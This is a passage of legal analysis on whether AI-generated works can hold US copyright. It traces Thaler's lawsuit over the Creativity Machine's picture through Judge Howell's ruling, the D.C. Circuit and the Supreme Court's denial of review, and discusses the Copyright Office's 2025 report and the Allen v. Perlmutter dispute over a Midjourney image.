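One of the Board's two reasons for rejecting Abbott's comparison with corporate authors was that a work made for hire depends on a contract, and the Creativity Machine cannot enter into one. In a footnote, the Board cited a 2007 English ruling that an automated system could not be a legal agent because only a person with a "mind" can be one.

The argument that a machine cannot enter a contract is decisive for commissioned works, because the Act requires a signed document. It is slightly weaker for employees, because the Supreme Court decides who counts as an employee by looking at the whole working relationship. Thaler's lawyers would later argue that his control over the machine made it function like an employee, but even under that approach an employee has to be a person.

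The Board's other, more fundamental reason was that the work-made-for-hire doctrine determines who owns a work, not whether copyright protects it. The doctrine does more than assign ownership, because the Copyright Act also makes the employer the legal author, but only of a work that someone has prepared. When a newspaper is the author of an article, for example, a reporter still wrote it. Abbott could therefore cite corporate authorship as an example of a non-human legal author, but not as an example of a work that nobody wrote.

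### How much human involvement is enough

In footnote 3, the Board said it did not need to decide when human involvement in a machine-made work would be enough for copyright, because Thaler had not asked for registration on that basis. The U.S. Copyright Office answered that question three years later in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). By then, millions of people could make pictures by typing a written instruction, or prompt, into a commercial image generator.

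The Office concluded that copyright does not cover material made purely by AI, or material where a person had too little control over the "expressive elements". It would judge each case on its facts, but said that prompts alone do not give enough control with the technology then generally available. Authors can use AI as an aid without losing copyright, and people can claim what they add by arranging or changing the output. According to Barry Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025), they can also claim their own material if it remains perceptible in the output. Under that test, Thaler's photographs would help him only if a viewer could make them out in the picture.

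More than 10,000 people and organizations had commented, about half of them on copyrightability. Most agreed that purely AI-made material has no copyright, but they disagreed about mixed cases. The Office tested its own prompt and found that the generator had filled in details such as the clothes beneath a robe. It also rejected the idea that repeated prompting makes a difference. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* explains that the Office compared that idea to the "sweat of the brow" theory that hard work earns a copyright, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Feist*.

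*Allen v. Perlmutter* is a direct challenge to this position. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He applied to register it that September with himself as the sole author and did not mention AI. The Office found out because the prize had made national news, as it recounts in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). (Abbott might reasonably see that as support for his complaint about concealment.)

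Allen told the examiner that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney offered four images each time. He eventually chose one, retouched it in Photoshop and increased its resolution. The examiner was willing to register Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. Allen declined, and the Office refused his application in December 2022 and twice more in 2023. He sued in September 2024, according to McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* (2024) reports that he hired Thaler's lawyer the following April.

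Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* describes how Allen compares Midjourney to a camera and relies on *Burrow-Giles*. He also attacks the Office's demand that a human execute the "traditional elements of authorship", a phrase that dates to the 1965 report. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* reports that law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting Allen.

The Office compares Allen to a customer. It cites a 1989 ruling that a woman who told programmers what her company needed was not an author of the software, and a 1990 ruling against a builder who gave a draftsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan. It also cites a 1991 case in which a man could be the author of a map that a printer had put together, because the printer only carried out his detailed directions. The question is whether Midjourney is more like the printer or the programmers.

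Allen's 624 attempts suggest that the programmers are the image's authors, since someone who could control the image would not need so many. The Office makes this argument, and adds that much of the result depends on Midjourney's training data and the random noise from which it builds each image. The argument is not conclusive, because photographers also take hundreds of shots and keep one, and they own the copyright even if the shot was lucky. But a photographer at least decides where to point the camera. Allen weakened his case by refusing to show the Office his prompts. A court reviewing the Office's refusal to register the image normally sees only what the Office saw, so it cannot check how much of the picture he specified.

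The U.S. Copyright Office said in its January 2026 brief that it had registered thousands of works made using AI. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described Allen's motion as undecided in July, and the news listing Mealey's Copyright (2026) shows no ruling in the case between mid-September and November 12. A decision for the Office might not settle how much prompting is enough. The Office accepts that judges must interpret the Copyright Act for themselves, but argues that they should defer to its findings of fact. Judge William Martinez could therefore uphold the refusal by finding that the Office judged Allen's evidence reasonably, without saying what an applicant with better documentation would have to show.

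## The 2022 lawsuit and its path to Judge Howell

The Review Board's letter of February 2022 was final, so Thaler could go to court. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the federal law on court review of agency decisions, generally allows suits only over final agency actions, and section 701(e) of the Copyright Act places the Register's actions under the APA. If Thaler had sued after Muller's 2020 letter, the government could have objected that he still had an appeal left within the Office.

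Thaler sued the Copyright Office and Perlmutter on June 2, 2022, in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. He named Perlmutter in her official capacity because the Copyright Act gives the Office's powers to whoever is Register. She faced no personal liability, and the suit would have continued against her successor if she had left the post.

### What the court could review

Under Section 706 of the APA, a court must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Most of that phrase concerns how an agency reasoned, such as whether it considered the relevant facts and explained its choice. Thaler mainly needed the words "not in accordance with law", because he argued that the Office had misread the Copyright Act.

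A judge reviewing an agency's decision works more like an appeals court. She reads the administrative record and decides whether the agency could lawfully reach its decision on that information. She does not find new facts, whereas in an ordinary lawsuit the two sides collect evidence and a trial settles the facts they dispute. Each side usually asks the judge to rule without a trial, a procedure called summary judgment.

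The agency is also limited to defending its decision on the reasons it gave at the time. The government noted in its February 2023 brief, which Brown Neri Smith & Khan reproduce in their appendix, that the Office had never considered whether the picture was original, since it did not know what works the machine had trained on. That was a fair question, but it could not justify a refusal based on the lack of a human author.

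The two sides disagreed about how much weight the Office's reading of the Act deserved. The government asked for "substantial deference" and said the human authorship requirement would also pass the *Chevron* test, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Thaler's lawyers replied that the requirement was not in any formal regulation, and that the court in the government's leading case, *Esquire v. Ringer*, had deferred to the Office's reading of its own regulation, not of a statute. Howell interpreted the Act herself without relying on deference, so the Supreme Court did not weaken her ruling when it abandoned *Chevron* in 2024.

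### What Thaler asked for

In *Complaint*, Thaler (2022) made a single claim, that the refusal violated the APA. He asked the court to order the Office to set aside the refusal, reinstate his application and pay his costs and attorney's fees. By January 2023 he was asking for more, and the order his lawyers drafted for Howell to sign would have required the Office to register the picture.

The government answered that a court reviewing a refusal under the APA cannot order registration. It cited *Atari Games v. Oman* (1992), in which the appeals court sent an application back to the Register to reconsider. Thaler's lawyers did not respond to this point, and the government treated it as conceded. Even if Thaler had won completely, the court would therefore probably have returned the application to the Office, which could then have asked about the training data or about Thaler's right to claim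 the copyright.

### The wording and purpose of the Act

Thaler based his first argument on the facts that the Copyright Act does not state that an author must be human and that American law has recognized companies as authors for more than a century. In their January 2023 brief, his lawyers also cited Merriam-Webster, which defines an author as "one that originates or creates something" and "one" as "a single person or thing". They concluded that the Creativity Machine "literally qualifies as an author".

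This is a thin basis for so large a change. They took the method from *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), in which the Supreme Court also began with dictionaries and concluded that "individual" in another statute meant a human being. Howell consulted dictionaries too and concluded that an author must be capable of intellectual, creative or artistic labor. She then turned to the history of copyright to decide whether only a human being could qualify.

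Thaler's lawyers had a stronger argument based on how long copyright lasts. The normal term is the author's life plus 70 years, but Congress set fixed terms for anonymous works, pseudonymous works and works made for hire. The lawyers argued that the Act therefore already provides for authors who do not die. The government had a good answer for anonymous and pseudonymous works. If someone records the author's real name in time, the term depends on the author's life, so Congress evidently assumed that these works had human authors. That answer does not cover works made for hire, because a company has no lifespan. For those, the government argued instead that a human employee still creates the work.

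Thaler also argued from the purpose of copyright. Abbott had already told the Office that copyright would encourage people to build creative machines. In the complaint, Thaler added that copyright is also meant to get works distributed, citing *Golan v. Holder* (2012). A film studio might want an exclusive right before it spends money on releasing a machine's film, even if the film cost little to generate. This is a sensible reason for Congress to protect such works. But in *Golan* the Supreme Court upheld a statute that Congress had passed, and Thaler wanted the court to act without one.

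He had the same difficulty with *Fortnightly v. United Artists* (1968), which he cited for the idea that courts must read old copyright statutes in light of "drastic technological change". The Supreme Court held that cable television systems did not infringe copyright by carrying broadcasts, but Congress changed that rule in the 1976 Act.

The government replied that machines need no economic incentive to create. This did not answer Thaler, who had said all along that the incentive was for the machine's owner. Howell nevertheless made the government's point in her opinion, writing that non-human actors need no promise of exclusive rights, and did not discuss the owner's incentives. Thaler had the better argument on this point, but it made little difference because Howell found the meaning of "authorship" settled and so had no ambiguity to resolve by looking to the Act's purpose.

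### A cow, a fox and a sculptor

Thaler accepted that the machine could not own a copyright, so he also offered three explanations of how the copyright had become his.

Thaler first argued from accession, the rule that whoever owns a cow also owns its calf, and claimed that he owned what his machine produced because he owned the machine. The UK Supreme Court would later refuse to apply this rule to DABUS's inventions. If the machine had been a 3D printer that made a physical painting, Thaler wrote, the painting would be his, and a digital picture should be no different. His lawyers later cited a ruling attributed to a sixth-century Irish king, "to every cow belongs her calf, therefore to every book belongs its copy".

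The painting example works against Thaler because section 202 of the Copyright Act separates owning an object from owning the copyright in the work it embodies. Someone who buys a canvas can hang or sell it, but the painter normally keeps the right to make prints. Thaler might well own a painting that came out of his printer and still have no copyright in the image. The Irish king's rule doesn't help him either, since it would give a copy to whoever owned the original book, even if someone else had written it.

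Thaler's lawyers also relied on section 204 of the Act, which lets a copyright transfer "by operation of law" without a signed document. Their examples included inheritance and company mergers, but in each of those cases somebody owned the copyright before it was transferred. The lawyers described Thaler in one passage as the original owner and in another as receiving a transfer from the machine. Neither description fits the Act easily, because the machine had no copyright to transfer and Thaler could hardly be the original owner after naming the machine as the author.

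The second route was first possession, the rule that a person who takes an unowned thing becomes its owner. Law students usually learn it from *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 New York case about a hunted fox. Thaler argued that if nobody else was entitled to the picture, it became his when he took possession. But as the government pointed out, an expressive work that nobody owns is in the public domain, and anyone may copy it. Saving an image file, unlike catching a fox, does not keep others from having the same thing, and Thaler had put this image on the web in 2016.

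His closest copyright precedent was *Houghton Mifflin v. Stackpole* (1939), a dispute over the American rights to Adolf Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. The court accepted the German publisher's possession of the manuscript as evidence that it owned the copyright. That reasoning helps a publisher with incomplete paperwork, but not someone whose work may never have had a copyright. Nobody in that case doubted that a human had written the book.

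### Work made for hire and *CCNV v. Reid*

The third route was the one Abbott had put on the application. In the complaint, Thaler conceded that an AI is not legally an employee but said that it "functionally behaves" as one. He relied on *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (*CCNV v. Reid*, 1989). In that case, an organization that worked with homeless people had commissioned a statue from the sculptor James Earl Reid, and both sides claimed the copyright. The Supreme Court held that "employee" in the Copyright Act has its ordinary meaning in agency law, which deals with people who act on behalf of others.

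To decide whether someone is an employee, the Court considered the hiring party's right to control how the work is done, along with twelve other factors. These include who supplies the tools, where the work happens, how long the relationship lasts, whether the hiring party can assign more projects, how it pays the worker, and whether it provides benefits and withholds taxes. No single factor is decisive. Reid had used his own tools in his own studio on a short job, and the Court found he was an independent contractor.

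Some of these factors appear to fit Thaler's machine, since he owned it, controlled it and could give it as many tasks as he liked. The government replied that a machine receives no benefits and pays no taxes, and Thaler's lawyers correctly answered that an employee need not satisfy every factor. The government's stronger objection was that an agent must be a person who agrees to act for someone else. The *CCNV* factors help a court decide whether a person who has been hired is an employee or a contractor, not whether a machine counts as a person.

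The government also warned that if using a machine meant employing it, a pencil or a piano could be an employee. Thaler's lawyers called the comparison absurd because a pencil does not make creative decisions. The machine does differ from a pencil, but that does not make it a party to an employment relationship.

Thaler's lawyers had a better answer to a smaller point, the government's argument that an employee must be human because Congress wrote of work done within "his or her employment". They noted that section 504(b) uses "him or her" for copyright owners, who are often companies. Howell accepted the government's argument in a footnote without mentioning this example. Her conclusion does not depend on the pronouns, because a company is a legal person and the Creativity Machine is not.

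The complaint also included a version of the work-for-hire argument for commissioned works, which qualify only with a signed agreement. Thaler argued that Congress required the signature to protect human creators, so a machine with no rights did not need it. The Act contains no exception for creators without rights, though protecting human creators may be why the rule exists. A stand-alone picture also falls outside the nine kinds of commissioned work that can qualify. Thaler's lawyers did not press this version in 2023.

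None of the three routes to ownership helps if the picture has no copyright, and Howell wrote that the ownership arguments "put the cart before the horse". Accession and first possession decide who gets a piece of property, and Thaler's lawyers said in March 2023 that they had never offered these rules as a reason for the copyright to exist. But work made for hire also makes the employer the legal author, and the lawyers tried to use this in their January brief, writing that "in this case the author is a human", meaning Thaler. If that argument had worked, Thaler would have been both the human author and the owner, but the court would first have had to accept the machine as an employee.

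### The timetable

On June 3, 2022, the clerk's office told Thaler's lawyers that their complaint lacked his address and that two summonses were missing, according to the docket in Brown Neri Smith & Khan's appendix. The lawyers fixed both problems that day, and the court assigned the case to Beryl Howell, then its chief judge. The government filed its answer on September 26. In October the two sides agreed on a schedule for filing the record and the briefs.

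The government filed the administrative record on November 8. Thaler moved for summary judgment on January 10, 2023, in a brief whose cover carried the case number of his Virginia patent suit. The government opposed the motion and filed its own on February 7, and Thaler replied on March 7. The government filed its last brief on April 5, a day late, and Howell accepted it. Thaler had asked for oral argument, but the docket shows no hearing before Howell ruled in August, and nobody testified about the machine or demonstrated it.

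### From "autonomously" to "directed"

Thaler had hardly mentioned his control over the machine to the Office, but the ownership arguments gave him a reason to emphasize it. In the 2018 application, he described the picture as created autonomously by the machine. In the complaint, he wrote that the machine had created it only at his "insistence" and operated only at his "direction". By January 2023, his lawyers were writing that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI to create the Work". They even suggested that the Office could have told him to list himself as the author.

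The government objected that none of this was in the administrative record. It said Thaler first made these claims in his January motion, which was not quite right, since he had already used the word "direction" in the complaint. But the complaint, which he filed almost four months after the Board's decision, was not part of the record either. The government added that directing a machine to make art is different from directing what a particular picture contains, and that only the second could matter for copyright. As for Thaler listing himself as the author, it called the defect in his application "substantive, not clerical".

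In their March reply, Thaler's lawyers denied that they were adding anything, and pointed to the sentence in Abbott's requests that called Thaler the machine's user and programmer. They repeated that the machine had made the picture autonomously, and said that his control was over the machine itself. This position made the different accounts easier to reconcile, because a person can tell a machine to produce a picture and leave everything in it to the machine. But it also gave up most of the support that the word "directed" might have provided for his claim to authorship, since a patron who orders a portrait and leaves the rest to the painter is not its author.

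Howell refused to consider the new account. She wrote that Thaler's statements about instructions and control "directly contradict the administrative record", and that it was too late to change the facts in a suit under the APA. In a footnote she said he had consistently told the Office that he played no role in creating the picture. That is slightly too strong, since the Office had also read that he was the user and programmer, though the sentence saying so did not explain what he had done to make this picture.

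The one question left on what Howell called "the record designed by plaintiff from the outset" was whether copyright covers a work that a computer generates autonomously.

### The rulings

Howell ruled for the Office on August 18, 2023, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". She relied on the Constitution's aim of encouraging people to create, on the cases the Board had cited, and on the 1909 Copyright Act, under which a "person" could secure copyright. The 1909 Act is weaker evidence than she suggested, because it also counted employers, including companies, as authors. She acknowledged that artists who use AI will raise harder questions about how much human input is enough, but said this case was "not nearly so complex". Thaler appealed in October.

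The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, affirmed the ruling on March 18, 2025. It held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, so it did not decide whether the Constitution does too. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but the court declined to consider this argument because he had given it up at the Copyright Office. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, which left the appeals court's decision in place without endorsing its reasoning.
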